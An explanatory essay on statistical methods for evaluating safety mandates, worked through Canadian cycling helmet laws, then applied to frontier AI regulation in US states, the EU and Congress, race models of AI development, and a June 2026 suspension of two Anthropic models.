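Y is the outcome in month T, T₀ is the month the rule starts, and X is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the trend before the rule, β₂ is the immediate jump and β₃ is the change in slope. The original article multiplied X by T, and a corrigendum (Lopez Bernal and colleagues, 2020) changed this to T − T₀. If admissions are steady at 100 a month and then fall by 1 a month from month 36, when a law begins, there is no immediate jump. β₂ is correctly 0 in the corrected equation, but it is 36 in the original, which looks like a sudden rise in admissions.

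The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Victoria's campaign against speeding and drink-driving breaks this assumption because it began at almost the same time as the state's helmet law. A change in how hospitals diagnose or record injuries can break it too. Italian hospitals, for example, had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000.

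Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise evaluators to decide in advance whether to expect a jump, a change in slope or a delay. Evaluators who pick the best-fitting shape after seeing the data are more likely to mistake noise for an effect.

### Comparing the change with another place

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a place that adopted the rule with the change in a place that did not. The table gives hypothetical head-injury admissions per 100,000 people.

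| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province with a helmet law | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Province without one | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −6 |

Without the law, the first province's admission rate would have fallen from 40 to 30 per 100,000 if it had followed the same trend as the second's. It fell to 24, so the law's estimated effect is 6 fewer admissions per 100,000, or a 20% reduction. The provinces can start at different levels because any fixed difference between them cancels out.

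The two provinces do have to share the same trend apart from the law, an assumption called parallel trends. The evaluator must also decide whether to measure that trend in admissions or in percentages. The second province's admissions fell by 10, or 20%. If the first province's admissions would also have fallen by 20% without the law, they would have reached 32, and the effect of the law would be 8 admissions, or 25%. The evaluator cannot tell from two periods of data which version is right.

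*Designing Difference in Difference Studies* (Wing, Simon and Bello-Gomez, 2018) recommends naming specific things that might change differently in the two places being compared, since these are easier to argue about than abstract trends. Governments also choose when to regulate. A province that passes a helmet law after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year even if the law has no effect.

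Researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel before the rule, but passing this check is not very reassuring. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examines whether an online consultation system changed how many antibiotics doctors prescribed. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups in the year before the later adopters started (p = 0.25). But if the small difference between them had continued in a straight line, the system's estimated effect would no longer have been significant in any period.

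### Helmet laws in Canada

*Helmet legislation and admissions to hospital for cycling related head injuries* (Dennis, Ramsay and colleagues, 2013) covers 66,716 hospital admissions for cycling injuries in Canada between 1994 and 2008. Six of the ten provinces adopted helmet laws between 1994 and 2003. The table shows how the rate of admissions for head injuries changed over those years, with 95% confidence intervals.

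| | Provinces with laws | Provinces and territories without |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | −54.0% (48.2% to 59.8%) | −33.1% (23.3% to 42.9%) |
| Adults | −26.0% (16.0% to 36.3%) | No change |

A simple difference-in-differences calculation makes the laws look very effective. Young people's rate fell to 46% of its earlier level in provinces with laws and to 67% elsewhere. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.69, a 31% reduction relative to provinces without laws. The same calculation gives a 26% reduction for adults.

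However, head injuries were already falling before the laws took effect, and the rate of decline did not change much when they did. After modelling the earlier trends, Dennis and colleagues could not detect a separate effect of legislation. A steady decline of 8.3% a year compounds to 54% over nine years, so a province where injuries were already falling at that rate could show the whole raw decline even if its law had no effect.

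The raw figure for adults is also larger than helmets could easily explain. If helmets prevent half of head injuries and helmet use rose from 40% to 60%, about the increase under Canadian laws that cover all ages, head injuries would fall by 12.5%. A drop in cycling could explain the rest, but the health surveys found no consistent drop among adults, and *The effects of provincial bicycle helmet legislation on helmet use* (2010) found no change in cycling after laws in Prince Edward Island and Alberta.

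The same calculation shows that the study is weak evidence that the laws did nothing. An effect of 12.5% would be hard to detect when the raw change for adults has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even before allowing for uncertainty about the trend. The data begin in 1994, so provinces that legislated early had few earlier years to estimate a trend from. If a province promoted helmets for several years before requiring them, extending its trend also assumes that the promotion would have kept working equally well without a law.

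Dennis and colleagues concluded that helmets protect cyclists but that the laws added little to existing safety campaigns, better cycling infrastructure and voluntary helmet wearing. University of Alberta researchers studied hospital and emergency records and concluded instead that legislation had reduced head injuries among both children and adults (described in Toogood, 2013, *Mandatory helmet laws decrease head injuries among cyclists of all ages*).

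### Triple differences and synthetic control

If provinces with and without a law were on different trends, people in the same province whom the law doesn't cover may provide a better comparison. Suppose a law applies only to children, and their head-injury admissions fall by 12 per 100,000 in the province with the law and by 5 in a province without it, a difference of 7. Adults' admissions fall by 4 and 1, a difference of 3. Something other than the law presumably caused the difference among adults, so subtracting 3 from 7 leaves an estimated effect of 4 fewer admissions per 100,000 children.

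This is a triple-difference design, which Chatterji and Markowitz used to study the move from bicycles to scooters. It no longer requires parallel trends in the two provinces, but whatever else differed between them must have affected children and adults equally. The design also fails if the law changes what adults do, and parents may start wearing helmets to set an example. Carpenter and Warman found that Canadian laws for all ages raised helmet wearing most among adults who lived with children. Four of the five studies in the Cochrane review *Bicycle helmet legislation for the uptake of helmet use* used adults as the comparison group for laws that covered children. If a children's law made adults safer too, subtracting their improvement would make the law look less effective than it was.

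The calculation gets harder when groups differ in other ways or adopt a rule at different times. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (2025) uses simulations to test subtracting one difference-in-differences estimate from another. In the smaller samples, the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 52% to 79% of the time.

Synthetic control is useful when no single place makes a good comparison. The evaluator averages several places, weighting them to reproduce the history of the place with the rule. Wing and colleagues cite a "synthetic California" made from states without tobacco-control programmes.

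Suppose a province had 40, 38 and 36 head injuries per 100,000 people in the three years before its law. One neighbour had 50, 47 and 44, and another had 30, 29 and 28. The average of the two neighbours matches the province in all three years, so it can serve as a synthetic province without the law. If the neighbours record 42 and 26 after the law takes effect, the synthetic province has 34. If the real province has 30, the estimated effect is a reduction of 4 head injuries per 100,000 people.

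The method assumes that a mixture that matched in the past would have kept matching without the law. Three years of matching is too short to justify this assumption, because some mixture will often fit by luck. A province with a higher rate than all the others can't be matched, since an average can't exceed its largest component. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison place as if it had passed the law. With nine comparison places, the place that actually passed the law would have the largest gap one time in ten by luck alone.

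### Head injuries as a share of all cycling injuries

All four designs can measure a change in head injuries without showing whether it came from helmets or from less cycling. Robinson's measure, head injuries as a share of all cycling injuries, helps separate the two effects. If injuries fall in proportion to cycling, a law that reduces cycling by 20% and leads enough people to wear helmets to prevent a quarter of the remaining head injuries would reduce head injuries by 40% but other injuries by only 20%.

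| Injured cyclists | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head injuries | 300 | 180 | −40% |
| Other injuries | 700 | 560 | −20% |
| All injuries | 1,000 | 740 | −26% |
| Head injuries as a share of all injuries | 30% | 24.3% | −19% |
| Head injuries per other injury | 0.43 | 0.32 | −25% |

If a and b are the numbers of head and other injuries per kilometre, and E is the number of kilometres cycled, the share is

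Ea ÷ (Ea + Eb) = a ÷ (a + b)

E cancels out, so less cycling cannot change the share by itself. If helmets had given no extra protection, this law would have left 240 head injuries and 560 others, still a 30% share. Helmets prevented 25% of head injuries, but the share falls by less than 25% because head injuries are also part of the total. The ratio of head injuries to other injuries falls by exactly 25%.

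Robinson applied this reasoning to data from Victoria, where cyclists' head injuries were 40% lower over the four years after the law. Their other injuries fell by almost as much, so she attributed most of the drop in head injuries to less cycling. If other injuries had fallen by 35%, for example, head injuries would have dropped by only 8% relative to them.

The share also doesn't show changes in crash risk that affect all injuries equally. If cyclists took more risks and crashed 10% more often, head injuries and other injuries would both rise and the share would stay the same. The share can also fall without any change in protection if the people who give up cycling are unusually likely to hurt their heads.

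Goldacre and Spiegelhalter considered it a strength of the study by Dennis and colleagues that it modelled head injuries as a proportion of all cycling injuries. This method helps to show whether a law made injured cyclists less likely to have head injuries. But the estimate leaves out the participation effect, so it is only one part of the law's population effect. The estimate could be zero even if the law had persuaded half of all cyclists to give up cycling.

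Studies that use only injured people have the same limit. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Mandatory Bicycle Helmet Legislation on Helmet Use and Injury Outcomes*, examined South Korea's 2018 helmet law, which carries no penalty. They matched 2,399 pairs of similar patients from hospital records of 7,653 injured cyclists.

### The exposure-adjustment trap

A mandate may change how far people travel. If it does, adjusting injuries for distance removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Researchers often make this adjustment to make comparisons fair, either by dividing injuries by distance travelled or by including distance as a control variable. It is sensible when they are comparing two roads.

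In the example above, injuries fell to 74% of their earlier level and cycling fell to 80%. Dividing 0.74 by 0.80 gives 0.925, so injuries per kilometre fell by 7.5%. An evaluator who adjusts for kilometres will correctly report this figure, but it leaves out the injuries avoided because people cycled less. The total effect on cycling injuries is a 26% reduction, and on a logarithmic scale about three-quarters of it comes from less cycling.

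Adjusting for distance cycled can even reverse the sign of a law's estimated effect on injuries. If cycling fell by 20% and risk per kilometre rose by 14%, as in the pessimistic calculation of safety in numbers, injuries would fall by about 9%, but after adjustment the law would appear to have increased them by 14%.

Leaving exposure out of the model is not always enough, because exposure also changes for reasons unrelated to the law, such as a wet summer or a new cycle path. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, analyse this problem for any bad control, the economists' term for a variable that affects the outcome's trend and that the policy changes. Including such a variable biases the estimate, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that no control for it was needed.

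One solution is to adjust for the variable's value before the policy, which the policy could not have affected (unless people anticipated it). Another is to estimate what the variable would have been without the policy and adjust for that. In a study of how losing a job affects earnings, these methods gave estimates about 30% smaller than either adjusting for workers' later occupations or leaving them out. Both methods can fail, because each relies on its own assumptions.

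An evaluation of a mandate can start by treating exposure as an outcome. If the distance cycled falls by 20% in a province with a helmet law and by 5% in a similar province without one, the law reduced cycling by about 16% (0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84). The same comparison for injuries gives the law's total effect, and dividing the injury ratio by the cycling ratio gives the change in injuries per kilometre. That change still combines the helmet's protection with selection and changes in behaviour, so it isn't the helmet's effect on an individual cyclist.

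*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to study an AI writing tool on Change.org. The petition website gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access to the tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to Australia, but the uncertainty interval ranged from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

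A tool that makes writing easier might attract people with weaker causes, which would lower the average outcome even if the tool helped everyone who used it. Corpus and colleagues therefore checked whether participation changed and found that it did not. They also got similar results among people who had written petitions both before and after the tool arrived. They estimated the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it, just as the total effect of a mandate includes people who ignore it.

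### Which harms to count

Even an unadjusted count of cycling injuries leaves out the injuries former cyclists suffer in whatever they do instead. If the same law caused scooter injuries to rise from 500 to 600, the cycling count would not include the additional 100.

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Kilometres cycled | −20% |
| Injuries per kilometre cycled | −7.5% |
| Cycling injuries | −26% |
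| Cycling and scooter injuries together | −11% |

The last row is closest to the population effect. Counting deaths or injuries from every cause would be more complete, because it would include harm from substitutes the evaluator had not thought of. But the law's effect is harder to detect in a broader outcome.

Suppose a region averages 20 cycling deaths, 200 road deaths and 20,000 total deaths a year. Even if the underlying risks never changed, these numbers would typically vary by about 4, 14 and 141, the square roots of the counts. A law that prevented 8 deaths a year might be detectable in cycling deaths after a few years, but it would be undetectable in deaths from all causes.

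A reasonable compromise is to add up the harms from the regulated activity and its likely substitutes, as the OxyContin researchers did when they combined deaths from heroin and other opioids. All-cause deaths can then serve as a rough check for an effect much larger than expected.

Harms that develop slowly need a different measure. Heart disease caused by lost exercise may appear decades after a law takes effect, too late for anyone to connect the two. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest using smoking rates instead of lung cancer to evaluate a smoking policy. An evaluator of a helmet law could similarly measure how much people exercise.

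### Early responses and spillovers

People may respond to a rule before it takes effect. Cyclists might buy helmets when a government announces a helmet law, and teenagers might hurry to get a licence before the requirements become stricter. This makes the last months before the start date a poor baseline. If harm falls from 100 to 90 after the announcement and to 80 after the law begins, comparing 80 with 90 gives a reduction of 11% instead of 20%.

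Wing and colleagues recommend testing whether outcomes change in the periods just before a policy starts. Evaluators can also leave out the transition period, as Corpus and colleagues did with 26 weeks when Change.org was testing its tool on some users. An early change may mean that people anticipated the law, or it may be unrelated to the law. For example, Robinson noted that the percentage of injured cyclists with head injuries in Halifax, Nova Scotia, apparently began to fall before the helmet law.

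A rule can also affect the places used for comparison. Suppose harm falls by 20 units where a rule applies, but 10 of those units move to a neighbouring area, so total harm falls by 10. A difference-in-differences study that used the neighbouring area as its comparison would estimate a fall of 30, because it would assume that harm would have risen by the same amount in both areas without the rule. If people in the neighbouring area copied the safeguard instead, the study would understate the benefit.

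More distant comparison areas reduce this problem, but their trends may be less similar. When much of the activity can move, the evaluator should add the neighbouring area's change to the total and compare both areas with a more distant one.

### Places that adopt a rule at different times

When several places adopt a rule in different years, a single unrelated event is less likely to explain the results. But the staggered timing can also bias estimates from the standard regression, two-way fixed effects, which gives each place its own baseline level and each year a change shared by all places.

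Suppose a law's effect grows over time. In the first province to adopt it, injuries fall from 100 to 90 in the first year and to 70 in the second. Another province adopts the law in the second year, and its injuries fall from 100 to 90. Injuries in the first province fall by 20 that year, so using it as the comparison makes the law appear to have added 10 injuries in the second province, although it reduced injuries in both.

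Newer methods avoid using places that have already adopted the rule as comparisons. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and compared the standard regression with two newer methods. The sign of the estimate changed in 14.9% of comparisons with one method and 12.0% with the other. Much of this was noise, since only 3.9% and 2.8% of comparisons, respectively, had both a sign change and a statistically significant difference between the estimates.

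The newer methods were also less precise, with standard errors 40% and 9% larger on average. The American studies of children's helmet laws predate these methods, but Hull's results suggest the problem is unlikely to have reversed their main findings. The studies would still be worth rerunning with the newer methods, particularly since some of their estimates were barely significant.

### Too few places and too few events

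A study with tens of thousands of injuries can have little statistical power, because everyone in a province shares its law, weather and road policies. Wing and colleagues explain that treating people in the same place as independent makes standard errors too small, so chance differences look like effects. Dennis and colleagues studied 66,716 admissions, but these came from only ten provinces and a few territories. More admissions from the same provinces would make the injury estimates for each province more precise, but would add little information about what would have happened without a law.

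For very rare harms, there may be no events at all to compare. If events happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). The largest rate still compatible with this at the 95% level is the one that makes the probability 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the event rate after ten years without an event is about 0.3 a year, or roughly one event every three years. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred years would take about 300 years without an event. Thirty countries could provide those 300 years in a decade if their risks were the same and independent.

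A period without events after a mandate is therefore weak evidence that the mandate worked. If the earlier rate was 0.2 events a year, there was a 14% chance of ten years without one even if the mandate had no effect. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every event and that the evaluator chose the period in advance. In one 17-year period, the FAA found no infant whom an aircraft child seat could have saved, which would give an upper bound of about 0.18 deaths a year. But that period began just after the last preventable death, and starting the count there makes flying look safer than the full record of three deaths in 32 years does.

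## How AI licensing would change who develops advanced models

Laws on advanced AI apply to very few companies. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that California's law covers about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If one of them delayed a model or stopped developing advanced models, it could change how much AI development takes place and how careful the average developer is. A single cyclist's response to a helmet law has little effect on the total because the law applies to so many people.

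### From registration to licensing

A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an official approves it. Registration only requires a company to tell the government who it is, disclosure rules require it to publish information such as test results, and audits have an outsider check its claims. Licensing is the most likely of these to reduce participation, because an official can refuse an application or take a year to decide, much as driving tests delay or exclude some teenagers.

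No American state yet licenses AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

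New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports. They will have 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering mandatory emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

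Illinois's SB 315 looks most like a licensing law. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to National Law Review. The company meets this condition by supplying information and paying fees, but no official has to decide that its model is safe. Annual independent audits begin in 2028.

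The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Since August 2025, developers above it have had to notify the European Commission, test their models for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. It does not approve models in advance, but it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

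Two proposals in Congress would let the US government stop a model. A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with lawmakers would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act.

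| Rule | Type of control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration and disclosure | Portal open; duties start in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration, disclosure and audit | Registration from January 2027; most other duties from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Notification, testing and disclosure; the Commission can withdraw a model | In force |
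| Anthropic's draft | Disclosure and outside evaluation; a judge can halt a model | Private draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The government can halt deployment | Under revision in the House |

The FRONTIER Act may become stricter. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

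A power to halt a model affects participation differently from a licence. A developer that needs a licence has to persuade the government and wait for its decision. With a halting power, the government has to find a reason to act and, under Anthropic's draft, persuade a judge, while everyone else carries on. Officials may also have other powers to stop a model. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks.

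Some proposals for international agreements include prior approval. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set computing thresholds. Two of these would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 operations and ban training runs above 10^27. Another would start at 10^22 and ban anything above 10^24. GPT-4 had already used about 20 times that upper limit in 2023.

### Who the thresholds cover

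The revenue threshold spares start-ups the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a company could spend billions of dollars training a model before it sold anything. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 would have covered such a company. It defined a large developer by computing costs of over $100 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Lawmakers later replaced this test with the revenue threshold. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts.

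The computing threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. From its conservative to its aggressive scenario, the projections range from about 10 to 80 models by 2027 and from 61 to 528 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, projects 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028.

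Public data cannot confirm that the number of models above 10^26 operations is near 30. Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25 operations, but only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Reaching 30 by January 2027 would take another 28 in about a year and a half. Brookings writes that no current model meets the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the Grok-3 estimate.

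Later figures are no more helpful. In September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. The computing used for leading language models had been growing about fivefold a year, which would have brought the largest run to roughly 3 × 10^27 by September. Growth may have slowed, but it seems more likely that developers stopped publishing enough information for outsiders to estimate the size of their runs. The figure of thirty is therefore plausible but unverified.

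The number of models matters more for licensing than for registration. Officials could easily handle registrations from five to eight companies. But Epoch's median projection is that the number of models will rise from 80 at the start of 2028 to 235 at the start of 2030, or about 78 new models a year. If each needed a three-month review, officials would have about 19 under review at any time. A shortage of qualified reviewers would then delay all developers, however careful they were.

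Epoch also acknowledges that its projection ignores how regulation would affect the number of models, which is the participation effect. The projection can therefore serve as a baseline for a licensing law, but not as a forecast of what would happen under one.

### How developers could respond

Companies can comply with the existing laws fairly easily. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that 12 of the 20 companies that had promised to publish safety policies had done so by December 2025. The legal duty changes less for companies that already had a policy, just as a helmet law changes less for cyclists who already wore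 helmets.

Developers can also publish a framework without becoming safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

Companies' compliance with existing state AI laws doesn't show that they would comply with a licensing law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law, so lawmakers in effect selected the rules that companies would find easiest to follow.

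Delay is a more likely response to a rule that requires approval. European privacy law provides a small precedent. In June 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after the Irish data-protection regulator said it had not received enough information. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, nearly four months after its release in Britain and the United States.

A regular delay would keep the public a little behind the frontier without stopping progress. If the computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, it grows by about half in three months. A permanent requirement for a three-month review would leave the public using models trained with about a third less computing than without the review. But if the licence covered only release, developers could keep using new models internally during the review, including to build the next ones.

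A developer could also stay below the threshold, which gets easier as methods become more efficient. Epoch cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, developers could match Grok 4 with fewer than 10^26 operations after one to three years. They could also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. New York's original law explicitly covered some distilled models, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the current definition as depending on the number of operations.

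Existing estimates are too rough to show whether developers are already limiting the size of their training runs. When Epoch infers a model's training compute from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so it could easily mistake a run deliberately kept to 0.9 × 10^26 operations for one of 2 × 10^26.

Meta has withheld models from the EU, though again mainly because of privacy law. It told Axios in July 2024 that it would not release its next models that could process images there, and the licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models excluded people and companies based in the EU. A developer would give up a much smaller market by leaving Illinois, which has under 4% of the American population, than by leaving the EU.

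A company would gain little by moving to avoid the state laws. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, and Mondaq interprets all three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in the state can use. A company would therefore have to turn away customers in the state as well as move. A licence required only for training would give it a stronger reason to move, because it could train elsewhere and still sell to the same customers.

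The first of these state laws is less than a year old, so it is too early to judge how much relocation or exit they will cause. Inflection, an American developer on Epoch's list, is one example of what exit can involve. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, for commercial rather than legal reasons. Inflection largely stopped competing at the frontier, but the people who left kept building AI at a bigger company. A count of developers would fall by one, although the amount of development might hardly have changed.

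### What happened to apps after the EU's privacy law

The closest measured precedent in software is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of available apps to exit and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

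The fall in entry may have mattered more than the exits. Developers cannot reliably predict which new apps people will like, so halving the number of new apps also eliminates some that would have become popular. Using a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

Applying these percentages to AI developers would be unwise. A few thousand dollars of legal work may make a small app unprofitable, but a $10 million compliance bill would be only 2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. Losing one app also has little effect on other developers, whereas if one of eight AI companies left, the rest could become considerably stronger.

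The GDPR did not require prior approval either, so it provides little evidence about the burden of waiting for a licence. The researchers also did not measure harm to privacy, so their results show the law's effect on participation but not its population effect. And since almost any app in the store could have had European users, it is hard to find a group of apps that the law did not affect.

The result on entry may still be relevant to AI. Epoch's projection of more than 200 models by 2030 depends partly on developers now below the threshold. A licence that had little effect on OpenAI or Google could discourage a company planning its first large training run, particularly if investors had to commit money before knowing whether the government would approve the model.

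### The race argument

Developers who accept restraint on their own may lose ground to those who don't. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026 when it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

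If licensing leads careful developers to stop, it creates the same selection problem as a safety mandate that leads careful cyclists to give up cycling. Suppose two developers do equal amounts of work, and the careful one causes 1 unit of expected harm a year while the careless one causes 4. If the careful developer stops and the careless one doubles its work by taking over all the customers, staff and investment, expected harm rises from 5 units to 8. If the careless developer takes over none of that work, expected harm falls to 4. Expected harm rises overall if the careless developer takes over more than a quarter of the careful one's work.

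Critics can object that every developer thinks of itself as the careful one, so all of them can use the argument to justify continuing. The argument is also weaker for a company with a long lead, which can pause for a while without being overtaken. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic to reverse the new policy.

A law that binds every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful, because rivals would have to take the same precautions. Anthropic's position is consistent on this point, since it dropped a promise that bound only itself and then proposed rules for all large developers. The company also has a commercial interest in the details of those rules, including the high threshold for halting a model.

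### When a common rule helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled such a race in *To Regulate or Not*. Each developer chooses whether to take safety precautions. A careful developer advances at speed 1. A careless one advances at a higher speed, s, but has a probability r of a disaster in which it loses everything. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers at the same speed share it. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy does better.

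In a short race, the prize is so large compared with the cost of precautions and the income earned along the way that both can be ignored. A careful winner's prize is worth 1 per unit of time. A careless winner finishes s times as fast, so its expected payoff is s × (1 − r), where r is the probability of a disaster. The table uses s = 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | Each of two careful developers | A careless developer against a careful one | Each of two careless developers |
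|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A careful developer gets nothing when competing against a careless one. At a 50% chance of disaster, each developer therefore does better by being careless, whatever the other does. But when both are careless, each gets 0.38, instead of the 0.50 each would get if both were careful. A common rule that enforced precautions would leave both better off.

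At 20%, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, even after allowing for disasters, so the same rule would make them worse off. At 90%, carelessness is so dangerous that developers tend to become careful without a rule. The boundaries between these cases come from comparing the payoffs. Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if 1 > s × (1 − r). Careful developers do better on average against an even mix of rivals if 1 > 3s × (1 − r). A rule therefore helps when

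1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, this range runs from 33% to 78%. Han, Pereira and colleagues also found that when the race is long, encouraging developers to take risks would improve welfare under some conditions.

The lower boundary counts only the developers' payoffs, so it is no reason to accept a 20% chance of disaster. Counting harm to the public makes the case for regulation much stronger. Suppose two careless developers also expose the public, with the same probability r, to damage worth ten times the prize. Precautions are then better overall whenever s × (1 − r) − 10r is less than 1, which is true for any r above about 4%. The upper boundary stays at 78% because developers still don't bear the public's losses.

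The penalty also has to be large enough to change the developer's choice. If the chance of disaster is 50%, the penalty for carelessness must exceed 25% of the prize to keep a developer careful when its rival is careful, and 37.5% when its rival is careless. For a prize worth $10 billion, the thresholds would be $2.5 billion and $3.75 billion. New York's maximum penalty for a repeated violation is $3 million. A developer that lost its licence, or whose model was halted by a judge, could lose the whole prize.

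In a later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and three colleagues found that punishing all risk-taking can produce worse outcomes than letting developers choose whether to make a binding safety commitment and punishing those who break it. The state laws are similar in that large developers write their own frameworks, and New York and Illinois can fine developers that don't follow theirs. But the laws require large developers to have a framework, so they can avoid the commitment only by writing a weak framework.

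The model also complicates the argument against unilateral restraint. If two careless developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 75%. If one of them becomes careful, the chance falls to 50%, although the careful developer loses the race. Unilateral restraint therefore helps if the danger comes mainly from accidents during the race. It is more likely to backfire if the main danger is what a careless winner would do with the technology, which the model leaves out.

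Whether a common rule solves the problem depends on how many of the competing developers it covers. In the model, a law that binds one developer but not its rival has the same effect as unilateral restraint, with the regulated company getting nothing and its rival getting 0.75. American state laws don't reach a foreign developer that neither works nor offers its models in those states, and their heavier duties don't apply to a well-funded start-up without revenue. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) call for models that include firms, users and regulators together. Such a model would need to include the developers that a rule leaves out, since they have the most to gain when it slows everyone else.

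## Where AI use goes when a model is restricted

If a government takes an AI model off the market, the model's users can switch to another within minutes, much faster than developers can respond. The effect on harm depends largely on which model those users choose. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days.

### The June 2026 suspension

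On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that queried Fable about every minute. It stopped working at 9:59 p.m., with an error message that directed him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

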